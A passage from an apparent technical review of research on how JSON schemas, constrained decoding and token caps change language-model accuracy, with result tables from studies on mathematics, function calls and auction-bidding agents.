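Among the closed models, GPT-5-nano lost an average of 5.2 points from the format request. Without masking, the averages of the three newer models rose, by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok gained most on ZebraLogic, where the template seemed to help them work through the clues in order. Masked JSON did not lower the average of any of the three.

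Masked XML, however, lowered GPT-5.4-nano's score on MATH-500 by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output in JSON and that the skill did not carry over to other grammars. If so, a model that stays accurate in JSON can lose accuracy when a developer switches to a less common format.

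### A study that blames the decoder

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with a similar design. The experiment used 200 grade-school problems from GSM8K, five random seeds and three open-weight models, with reasoning traces turned off. Verma measured accuracy when the output was freeform, when JSON was requested, and when constrained decoding enforced JSON.

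| Measure | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, freeform | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy, requested JSON | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy, constrained decoding | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Cost of request, in points | −4.2 (a gain) | −5.7 (a gain) | 3.4 |
| Further cost of masking, in points | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

The first run had given the opposite result. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in freeform output, although it normally gets about 92% on these problems. Verma had left its reasoning trace on, so most responses hit the token cap before reaching an answer. If Verma had not noticed that the score was implausible, the effect of truncation would have been mistaken for an effect of the format.

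Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered its MATH-500 score by 9.1 points and that masking lowered it by another 6.5. On GSM8K, Verma found that requesting JSON raised the model's score and masking then lowered it by about a point. The choice of model therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. GSM8K is much easier than MATH-500, so the format may do less harm there. Verma's chapter gives neither the JSON schema nor the token cap, so any fuller explanation is conjecture.

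Verma's claim that the decoder causes the accuracy loss also depends heavily on the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 4.4 points for the other two models, in the same range as the 4.3-point loss that *The Format Tax* reports for mathematics with JSON output.

The Llama result may come from how the model responds to an unenforced request for JSON. It can write its working in prose first and add the JSON at the end, and a lenient grader will still find the answer. A mask forces the output to begin with a brace, so any working must go inside the fields. If Verma's schema had no field for working, the 25 points would reflect the loss of written reasoning more than any distortion by the mask. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that the same model scored 60.3% on GSM8K when asked for JSON, not far from the 55.2% that Verma measured with masking.

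How much of the accuracy loss is attributed to the format request, and how much to the mask, depends on how well the model follows instructions. Any loss from writing in the format is attributed to the request if the model uses the format when prompted, and to the mask if it does so only when forced. Both cases were common in *The Format Tax*, where 55.7% of the open-weight models' outputs followed the requested format without masking.

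Verma also tested function calls, which are closer to an agent's work than arithmetic. The benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, compares a model's call with the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, which had lost 25 points on word problems, made the right call 55.5% of the time both with and without an enforced schema. Mistral-7B's score didn't change either, while Qwen3-8B rose from 52.0% to 57.5%, probably because the schema corrected the format of calls that were otherwise right. Simple calls need little written reasoning, so a schema has less of it to displace. Ray's calendar test is a counterexample, because a small model copied a number wrongly under masking.

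### Schema size and the token cap

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that a format lowers accuracy only when the task already takes up most of a model's capacity. The main test used 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Fan requested JSON without enforcing a schema, so masking did not affect the main results.

The schema was far larger than the two-field one in *The Format Tax*. Before the final answer, the model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values with their units, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, verify every step and suggest another method. The prompt was 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for the freeform one. To separate the effect of the format from that of the extra work, Fan added a control in which the model was told to write the same contents in prose under plain headings.

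| Model | Freeform | Detailed prose | Large JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On GSM8K, by contrast, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. Fan attributes the gap between detailed prose and JSON to the format itself, which would put the loss from JSON at 28 points for Haiku and 19 for GPT-4o-mini.

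Fan's main experiment capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit that limit. When Fan raised the cap, most of Haiku's 28-point accuracy loss disappeared.

| Haiku's output | Token cap | Outputs that hit the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Large JSON schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Large JSON schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Large JSON schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

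With the highest cap, Haiku's JSON score is slightly above the 80.7% it had reached in detailed prose. Most of the apparent accuracy loss from JSON was therefore due to a lack of tokens. Haiku is prone to running out of tokens because it writes at length. On problems that both Claude models solved in freeform output, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet used 94.

Fan reports no parse failures, but when the JSON did not parse, the marking rule took the last number in the text. A truncated answer could therefore still yield a number from the middle of the working, and 45 of the 49 truncated answers were wrong. In an agent pipeline, the truncated answers would have been parse failures.

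GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for an accuracy loss that neither token masking nor truncation can explain. Its accuracy fell 28 points with JSON output, even though none of its JSON answers hit the cap. Raising the cap to 8,192 tokens left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 36%. Judging by the prose control, about nine points of the loss come from the extra instructions and the rest from the format.

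Fan then varied the size of the schema. The smallest one held only the answer, the next added a single reasoning field, and the medium one had an approach, a list of steps and an answer. (The freeform scores differ a little from those above because Fan ran this experiment separately.)

| Model | Freeform | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
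| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No model did noticeably worse than in freeform output when the schema had one reasoning field and an answer. This schema is also the closest to a rationale followed by a list of actions. Accuracy losses grew with schema size, but Fan notes that prompt length, number of fields and nesting all increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

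Judging by the table, schema size and the token cap seem enough to explain most of why Haiku lost nothing in one paper and 36 points in the other, though the papers also used different problems. Lee and colleagues used two fields and a cap of 8,192 tokens, while Fan's headline result combines the large schema with a cap of 2,048. In Fan's tests, Haiku lost nothing with a small schema and only 4.7 points with the large schema and a cap of 8,192 tokens.

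### A result that did not replicate

Fan's argument depends on a strong model performing well with the large schema, and Sonnet 4.6 is the example. Sonnet scored 93% with this schema in the original runs. When Fan later repeated the condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions were stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic served the model, and keeps the original figure in the table.

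The provider may have changed something, but Fan could not verify this from outside. The new scores also resemble Haiku's under the 2,048-token cap. If Sonnet had started writing longer answers, truncation could have caused the drop, but Fan does not report how many of the repeated answers hit the cap. Whatever the cause, the same prompt and model name gave accuracies 30 points apart, so the claim that strong models can handle a large schema without losing accuracy is much weaker than it appeared from the original table.

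Across four models and four harder benchmarks, JSON reduced accuracy less when a model scored higher on the other benchmarks (*p* = 0.004). This supports the capacity theory but doesn't establish it, because with only four models, many other differences between them could produce the same pattern. Haiku and Sonnet had nearly the same freeform accuracy on the MATH problems, so accuracy alone does not capture what Fan means by capacity.

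Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, to see whether a stronger model would also lose accuracy on hard enough problems. The model's score fell from 96.2% in freeform output to 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in freeform output and three only in JSON, a difference that is not statistically significant. A similar four-point fall on GPQA Diamond was also not significant. Pooling the two benchmarks gives a significant result, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data. The format made no difference on 500 problems so hard that Opus solved fewer than 30% of them.

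MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions are closer to an agent's choice from a list. On these, JSON raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. The schema had fields for analysing the options. Fan suggests that going through options one by one suits legal questions, while physics needs a chain of derivations. The figures are rough, since each subject had only 100 questions and one run, but they suggest that a schema can help when its fields match how a good decision-maker would work through the problem.

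### When the output leaves no room for reasoning

The prompt told GPT-4o to respond with only the JSON, and the answer-only schema had no field for reasoning. This explains its fall to 17% accuracy more simply than capacity does. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini lost little or no accuracy under the same instruction, but it wasn't enforced, so they may have written out their reasoning anyway.

A forced function call makes it harder for a model to write outside the required format. On the MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in freeform output, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the large requested schema and 10% when Fan forced it to submit its answer through a function. The median output shrank from 752 tokens to 328, and no text came before the call. Fan's published prompts do not include the function's arguments, so it is unclear how much reasoning those arguments allowed.

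The function format alone did not cause this collapse. When Fan made the function optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on only eight of 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning as text and then called the function in the same response. It also scored 57%, about the same as in freeform output. Haiku scored 88% when it could write text before the call. A forced call removes that text, which is the only place where a model without a reasoning trace can work through a problem at length.

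*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why restricting a model's output to a grammar can lower accuracy. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token. Earlier work had shown that this kind of computation can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits of threshold gates. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must answer in a single token, so it cannot solve problems outside that class.

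An answer-only grammar probably prevents a transformer from determining whether a path leads from one point to another in directed networks of every size. The transformer could do this only if two complexity classes that most experts believe to be different are the same. Written reasoning removes the limit because each token becomes part of the input for the next. With enough tokens, a suitable transformer can simulate any step-by-step program that runs in polynomial time.

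The proof covers every grammar with a finite set of possible outputs, however large, so it would technically cover a schema that capped the rationale at 30 words and allowed three actions. But the result is about what is possible on inputs of unlimited size, and it doesn't predict how many points a particular model will lose on a particular benchmark. It also doesn't apply to a model that writes a long reasoning trace before the constrained part begins.

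### How masking distorts a whole output

Masking can also change an agent's choice even when the schema leaves plenty of room to reason, because it ignores how likely each allowed token is to lead to valid output, as in the ceasefire example. Suppose an output can start with token A or token B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Without masking, the model would produce valid output 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Both tokens are allowed, so a masked model still picks A 60% of the time.

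Now suppose the model writes without a mask and the pipeline discards every invalid output. Valid outputs starting with A make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of all outputs, and valid outputs starting with B make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A therefore starts 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%, of the remaining outputs. If A opened an attack and B a negotiation, the masked agent would attack about four times as often as this one (60% versus 14%).

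Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, turned this second calculation into a target for decoding. Let *c* be the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, would end up with a valid output. They call it expected future grammaticality. The correct probability for the next token is then

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; c(x_{\le t})}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid x_{<t})\; c(x_{<t},\, y)}$$

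Ordinary masking uses the same formula but replaces *c* with 1 whenever it is above zero. The two rules give nearly the same result if all allowed tokens are about equally likely to lead to a valid output. This is roughly true for a capable model with the list of actions in its prompt.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the distortion by prompting the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without a mask, the output ended in 1 about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model started with 0, the mask forced it to produce 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers a model that assigns every string the same probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

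Computing *c* exactly is not feasible because it would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by drawing complete outputs until one is valid. A pipeline that requests JSON and retries with the same prompt after each parse failure is doing rejection sampling, so the outputs it accepts follow the correct distribution. This works well when most outputs are valid but becomes very slow when few are.

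Park and colleagues propose a faster approximation called ASAp. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability went to invalid continuations. It then uses these records to lower its estimates of *c* for the next sample. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the true values. The first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, though, so the method doesn't help an agent that draws one output per turn.

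Other methods trade accuracy for speed in different ways. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares methods by how far they go back after an invalid token. Masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning, while the paper's own method usually returns to a recent point where the model was uncertain. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a sample so that the results approach the target distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid openings that end badly. Some serving software speeds up generation by checking several proposed tokens at once. According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), this does not remove the distortion.

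These methods bring the output closer to what the model would have written, but that is not always a better answer. If a schema has no room for reasoning, even perfect sampling only reproduces the model's guesses made without reasoning. Lee and colleagues did not test any of the methods, but their results suggest a limit on the average gain for open-weight models, since masking accounted for only 1.6 of the 5.8 points lost. The gain could be larger for a model like the Llama that Verma tested, but only if distortion caused its loss.

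### Letting the model reason first

Delayed formatting lets a model reason freely before its answer is put into a template. Lee and colleagues used a second call to put the freeform answer into the schema. They compared this with formatting in a single call across the same 72 combinations of open-weight model, benchmark and format. The second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and lowered it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. For most models, this brought accuracy back to the freeform level or above it.

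Turning on the reasoning trace in a single call raised accuracy by a larger average of 9.2 points, but significantly lowered it in 11 combinations. The clearest evidence that a trace protects accuracy when JSON is requested comes from the Qwen models. With the trace on, Qwen3-32B's freeform score on MATH-500 rose from 84.4% to 93.7%, and requesting JSON then changed the score by at most about one point.

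The evidence from the OLMo models is harder to interpret. OLMo 3 7B's freeform score on ZebraLogic dropped from 69.3% to 51.7% when the reasoning trace was on, perhaps because long traces hit the 8,192-token cap before the model gave an answer. If so, a required format could do little further harm to those responses. Adding a second call then raised accuracy about 14 points above the 51.7% baseline, which reformatting alone could not do. The second prompt included the original task, so the model may have solved some problems afresh.

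In writing tasks, a second call reduced the quality loss more than a reasoning trace did. Asking Qwen3-8B for LaTeX lowered the quality of its prose by 13.7 points when it wrote and formatted in a single call, and by 6.1 points when it reformatted a finished text in a second call. With the reasoning trace on, the single-call loss was still 11.9 points. An agent that sends messages to people or other agents might therefore write worse messages inside a template even if it reasons beforehand.

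Fan's prompt told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then convert the solution to JSON, all in one response. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% with the large schema, and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% compared with 37.4%. Fan takes this as evidence that reasoning and formatting compete. But the JSON in the second phase had only three top-level fields, so the comparison changed the size of the schema as well as when the model filled it in. In the schema-size experiment, the models wrote JSON from the start, with a single reasoning field followed by the answer. All three models whose accuracy had dropped with the large schema did at least as well this way as with the two-phase prompt. Developers with large schemas may therefore find it easier to remove fields than to delay the formatting.

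Some methods switch the constraint on partway through the output, so the model can reason freely and the syntax is still guaranteed. CRANE, which Banerjee and colleagues built on their theory, alternates between free text for reasoning and masked text for the parts that software has to read. In their example, a model has to write a formula for the cost of hiring a vehicle. It writes a valid but wrong formula when masked throughout, and gets the syntax wrong when it reasons freely with no mask. With CRANE, it reasons in prose, is masked only while writing the formula, and gets it right. On a mathematics benchmark and a logic benchmark, CRANE was up to 10 points more accurate than the alternatives.

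The trigger token in Nguyen and colleagues' *Thinking before constraining* serves the same purpose, since masking begins only after it. In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a method by Avinash Reddy and colleagues, the model first writes a complete freeform draft, then generates the constrained output with the draft in its context. According to Lee and colleagues, both methods recover accuracy that constrained decoding loses, and Nguyen and colleagues' method needs only one pass.

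A reasoning model with structured output already works much like this, because its trace comes before the JSON. In a small test by Fan, turning on extended thinking raised Opus 4.7's JSON score on the AIME problems from 91.0% to 94.7%. Separate formatting calls are therefore most useful when a model has no trace or when a forced function call removes it.

Using a second call to produce the JSON also carries a risk for agents that benchmark scores don't show. The call roughly doubles the number of tokens and gives the model another chance to decide. If its prompt includes the original briefing, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model may put a different action into the JSON from the one it chose in its draft. Such a change can correct a mistake on a mathematics problem, but in a war game the pipeline would carry out an action that the model's reasoning did not support. Giving the second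 call only the draft and the schema would reduce this risk, and a developer could measure the remaining risk by comparing the action in the draft with the one in the JSON.

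## What happens when a cap cuts reasoning off

A token cap stops a model's reasoning at a set length, even if the reasoning is unfinished. Some researchers expect this to do little harm because they think a model usually reaches its answer early and spends the rest of the trace checking it. Others expect the cap to remove the most important part of the reasoning, because a model comparing several options may not identify the best one until it reaches the last.

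*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) supports the first view. In one test, removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by only 8.6%. The cuts came at transition points, where the model was unsure what to write next. A token cap is less selective and can interrupt a calculation. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), whose title states the same view, describes a finer test. After every step of a trace, the software adds the marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. The resulting answers show when the final choice first appeared and whether it changed later.

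In both tests, the software asks for an answer after cutting off the reasoning. An ordinary cap doesn't prompt for one, so if the trace uses up all the tokens, the response ends without an answer, no matter how early the model settled on one.

### Finished traces and cut traces

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, show how the damage from an ordinary cap depends on the share of traces that finish. Let *L* be the number of tokens a model would use on a question if nothing stopped it, and let *F(b)* be the share of questions for which *L* is no greater than the cap *b*. On those questions the model finishes, and its accuracy is *α<sub>c</sub>*. On the rest the cap cuts it off, and its accuracy is *α<sub>t</sub>*. Multiplying each accuracy by the size of its group and adding the two gives the accuracy over all questions:

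$$\text{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + \bigl(1 - F(b)\bigr)\,\alpha_t$$

In an invented example, suppose 60% of reasoning traces finish under a cap, and the model answers correctly in 90% of those but in only 10% of the ones cut off. Its accuracy is then 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58%. If the same model gets 70% right when it answers directly, without reasoning, then reasoning under this cap lowers accuracy by 12 points, even though the model does better when it finishes. If a higher cap lets 95% of traces finish, accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%, which is 16 points higher than answering directly.

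Setting the formula equal to the direct accuracy *D* gives the share of traces that must finish before reasoning breaks even:

$$F^* = \frac{D - \alpha_t}{\alpha_c - \alpha_t}$$

In the example, this is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. A larger share of traces has to finish when the model is better at answering directly.

The decomposition holds for any set of results, so using it to predict performance at an untried cap requires estimates of the two accuracies at that cap, and both change with the cap. Traces for easy questions tend to finish first, so accuracy on finished traces under a low cap overstates the model's ability. Raising the cap adds harder questions to that group.

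### How large the cap has to be

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen models with and without a reasoning trace under the same caps.

| Model and benchmark | Token cap | Direct answer | With reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 512 | 95.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 4,096 | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
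| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

In the second row, 37.4% of the traces finished within 512 tokens, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the other 62.6%, 31.8% were right, which gives an overall accuracy of 56.9%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B needed a cap of 2,048 tokens to be as accurate with reasoning as with direct answers, and reasoning then used about five times as many tokens (744 on average against 153). Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the same pattern in Fan's test, where its accuracy recovered once the cap no longer cut off its long JSON answers.

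The 31.8% figure is too optimistic for agents because the marking software, as in Fan's study, fell back on the last number in the text, which is sometimes the right answer to a maths problem. An agent pipeline can't safely treat the last action mentioned in an unfinished trace as the chosen one. If every cut trace had counted as wrong, accuracy at 512 tokens would have been about 37%. Nie and colleagues report accuracy below 6% without answer recovery, but that conflicts with their count of finished and correct traces. The lower figure may include only the 6.1% of outputs that had an explicit final-answer marker.

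They also conclude that the loss grows with model size, because the 27-billion-parameter model finished only 0.7% of its traces within 512 tokens. A difference between model generations explains their data better. Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.5% at that cap, lower than the larger Qwen3.5 model, while the older Qwen3-32B scored 60.0% on a sample of 120 problems, slightly above Qwen3-8B. The newer generation seems to write longer traces, so a developer who upgrades the model and keeps the old cap could make an agent worse.

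Caps reduce accuracy more on harder questions. Under a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on solved 81.4% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 21.6% of the hardest. The break-even cap also varied across five tasks outside mathematics, from about 512 tokens for Boolean expressions to more than 2,048 for judging what caused an event. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from a different model family, also improved as the cap rose, from 19.9% on GSM8K at 256 tokens to 59.6% at 512. It has no mode for answering directly, so its results don't show whether it would have done better without reasoning.

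### Choosing a bid before the tokens run out

In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) tested caps on a task much closer to an agent's turn. A model sees what an item is worth to it and five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. It has to pick the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the difference between the item's value and the bid. In an invented example where the item is worth $200, a $120 bid with a 30% chance of winning earns $24 on average, a $150 bid with a 60% chance earns $30, and the bid most likely to win, $180 with a 90% chance, earns the least, at $18.

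Khaleti and colleagues built 216 menus from eBay closing prices and 216 from AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market, and gave them to six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The best choice from each menu can be calculated exactly, so the loss from any other choice is known. In one set of runs, each model had to reason for an exact number of tokens and then choose. In another, it could stop by itself, under a cap of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens.

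Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B's bids earned 75.2% of the best possible profit on the eBay menus, while the calculator's earned 98.1%. With 768 tokens of reasoning, the model reached 91.6%, closing 72% of the gap. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed for each model on eBay.

| Model | 256 tokens | 768 tokens | Own stop, cap 1,024 | Own stop, cap 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9 | 85 | 96 | 99 |
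| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 72 | 91 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 66 | 87 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 | 72 | 89 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 15 | 42 | 49 | 91 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 3 | 65 | 72 | not run |

The first 256 tokens of reasoning produced almost no gain. The gain came later, as the models finished evaluating their options. With seven bids to consider, the median trace took 544 to 840 tokens, depending on the model, to evaluate them all. At that rate, evaluating all 27 actions in the war game one by one would take roughly 2,100 to 3,200 tokens, though a model may not need to examine every action.

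The three Qwen models and the DeepSeek model lost mainly because the cap came too early. In one trace, Qwen3-4B had worked out that bid A was the most profitable so far. It was cut off while calculating bid E and chose C, the highest bid on the menu. When Khaleti and colleagues let the same trace continue, the model finished calculating E and picked A. All these choices were valid options, so an agent pipeline would have placed the worse bid without raising an error.

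With a cap of 4,096 tokens, these four models stopped reasoning on their own after a median of 980 to 1,390 tokens and hit the cap in at most 1.1% of decisions. The reasoning cost between 0.45 and 1.11 cents per decision. Khaleti and colleagues calculate a break-even point by dividing the cost of 768 tokens by the share of the best possible profit that those tokens add. For Qwen3-14B, the most expensive model, the tokens cost 0.75 cents and add 16.7% of that profit, so they pay for themselves once the best bid is worth about 4.5 cents. The least valuable menu in the study offered $1.75. However, the items included watches and game consoles, and reasoning could cost more than it earns for an agent bidding a fraction of a cent on each advertisement shown.

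### Losses that a larger cap does not explain

Phi-4-mini-reasoning often worked out the right bid and then gave a different one. When its trace stated a choice, that choice was the best option 94% of the time, but the letter it returned was the best option only 55% of the time. This happened largely because the software asked for the letter while the reasoning block was still open, without first adding the marker that ends the trace. Adding the marker raised the model's recovery at 768 tokens from about 42% to 84% on eBay, and from 24% to 81% on AuctionNet. A developer who cuts off a trace and immediately asks for an action could make the same mistake.

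All six models sometimes passed over the best option after writing down the value of every bid. Khaleti and colleagues classify this as a failure of the models, not of the cap. That is less clear for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, because nearly all of their loss disappeared when they could finish reasoning. A model that has written down every value may still need a few more lines to compare them. Granite-3.2-8B is better evidence of a weakness in the model itself, since it almost always stopped on its own before 768 tokens. Passing over the best option still made up 55% of its remaining loss, and arithmetic errors another 27%. For the other five models, arithmetic errors explain at most 5% of the loss, or 17% if every value that the checking software misread was also a miscalculation.

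The wrong answers also skewed toward the highest bid. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, that bid made up 40 to 48% of wrong answers, compared with about 18% if the models had picked a wrong option at random. The options were in random order, so their position does not explain this. A bidder that keeps choosing the highest bid will consistently overpay, and averaging over many runs will not remove the error.

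Asking Qwen3-8B for more orderly reasoning that ended with a list of each option's expected profit lowered its recovery at 768 tokens from 66% to 44%. Of the 107 new errors, 61 came from lists that were cut off before they were complete.

Khaleti and colleagues could catch many of the errors because they had the reasoning traces. Their software read the value the model wrote for each option and flagged any bid that did not match the highest value. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's bids raised recovery at 768 tokens to between 84% and 100%. This method requires a visible trace and a decision that can be reduced to one number per option. Few diplomatic or military choices can be reduced that way.

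### Answering from an unfinished trace

A pipeline can also keep a cut trace and use a second call to get an answer from it. Nie and colleagues tried this on 106 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-8B had not finished within 512 tokens when answering directly. With reasoning on, the model hit a 1,024-token cap on all 106. Taking the answer from the cut output gave 10.4% accuracy. When the model read the cut trace in a second call and answered without further reasoning, accuracy rose to 35.8%.

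The same idea lowered accuracy on easier problems. Qwen3-8B solved 87.0% of GSM8K when it answered directly, but only 67.6% when it first read 256 tokens of its own unfinished reasoning. Nie and colleagues therefore try a direct answer first and turn to reasoning only if the direct answer runs out of tokens. On the full MATH-500 set, this method scored 74.0% with a reasoning cap of 4,096 tokens, compared with 71.0% when the model reasoned about every problem.

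Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, asked whether another model should choose the answer when reasoning is cut off. They saved complete traces from seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, on five multiple-choice benchmarks, then cut them at various lengths. If a trace had finished by the cut, they kept its answer. Otherwise, either the original model had to answer at once, or Jev did. Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe AI, scores a fixed list of options without writing any text. It received the question, the options and about the last 1,000 tokens before the cut.

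| Reasoning tokens allowed | Original model answers | Jev answers | Cost when the original model answers, relative to a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 22.2% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 57.7% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% | 88.3% |

The full runs averaged 76.9% accuracy. A developer who cuts reasoning at 1,500 tokens and asks the same model for an answer saves over 60% of the cost and loses about five points, which is good evidence that much of the later reasoning doesn't change the answer. But the loss was uneven. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from 88.3% to 72.9% on GPQA Diamond. The averages also include traces that finished before the cut. Among only the traces that the cap cut off, the original models got 56.4% right and Jev got 64.8%.

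Reading a trace can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. After the first tenth of a trace, 6.2% of Jev's answers had changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. At the end of the trace, the figures were 14.4% and 5.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the first tenth lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.4 points, but reading the end of the complete trace raised it by 10.9. On MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, the first tenth raised accuracy by 8.6 points. The useful part of a trace comes early in some tasks and late in others, so no single cap suits both.

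In an agent built this way, the reasoning trace would come from a model that did not choose the action. Jev, which makes the choice, got 68.0% right with no trace, more than the original models got after 500 tokens of reasoning, so it draws on a good deal of its own knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, by itself at a low effort setting. It cost less than each of the seven combinations with Jev at 1,500 tokens and was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. Developers who want to save money may do better to choose a model that reasons briefly than to cut off one that reasons at length.

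### Clipping a trace and training a model to be brief

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on the same model. Their training method treats the stretches of text where the model is more confident than in the rest of its response as the core of the reasoning. When a response exceeds its length limit, the training discourages the rest. In one trace, Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 17 times. After two early instances, it checked whether it had misread the question, but after a later one it reopened a step it had already confirmed and wasted about 700 tokens. The training aims to remove this second kind of rechecking.

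| Qwen3-4B | Average tokens | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, cap of 8,192 | 6,132 | 62.4% |
| Untrained, cap of 2,048 | 2,018 | 31.9% |
| Trained, first variant | 1,886 | 61.0% |
| Trained, second variant | 2,026 | 62.3% |

The lower cap cut off 93.3% of the untrained model's responses and halved its accuracy. The trained models used about the same number of tokens and lost almost no accuracy. This is strong evidence that much of a long reasoning trace is unnecessary and that a cap is a poor way to remove the excess.

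The comparison slightly favors the trained models, because they could still write up to 8,192 tokens. On AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, they averaged 2,253 and 2,532 tokens, so some of their answers must have exceeded 2,048. But this flexibility is also a large part of their advantage. A model that has learned to be brief can write less on easy problems and more on hard ones, while a fixed cap mostly cuts off reasoning on the hard ones.

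A small number of long answers can greatly affect a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.2% on MATH-500 with a limit of about 2,000 tokens and 99.4% with a limit of 8,000, although its average answer grew by only 111 tokens. On AIME, its score rose from 10% to 80%. Zeng and colleagues describe the lower limit as an instruction in the prompt, but two other models in the same comparison averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME, which suggests that a hard cap also applied.

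Training a model to reason briefly can also reduce its accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found that too much pressure can make a model repeat itself, so that its answers get longer while its accuracy collapses. When they applied the method to a version of Qwen3-4B that already answered without a trace, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 52.1% or lower. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports a similar loss in models trained to choose between options. On decisions that need calculation, training with a soft budget of 512 reasoning tokens gave 52.9% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for a budget of 3,072. These figures also don't show whether a trace shortened by training still discloses what influenced the answer.

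### When stopping a model makes it more accurate

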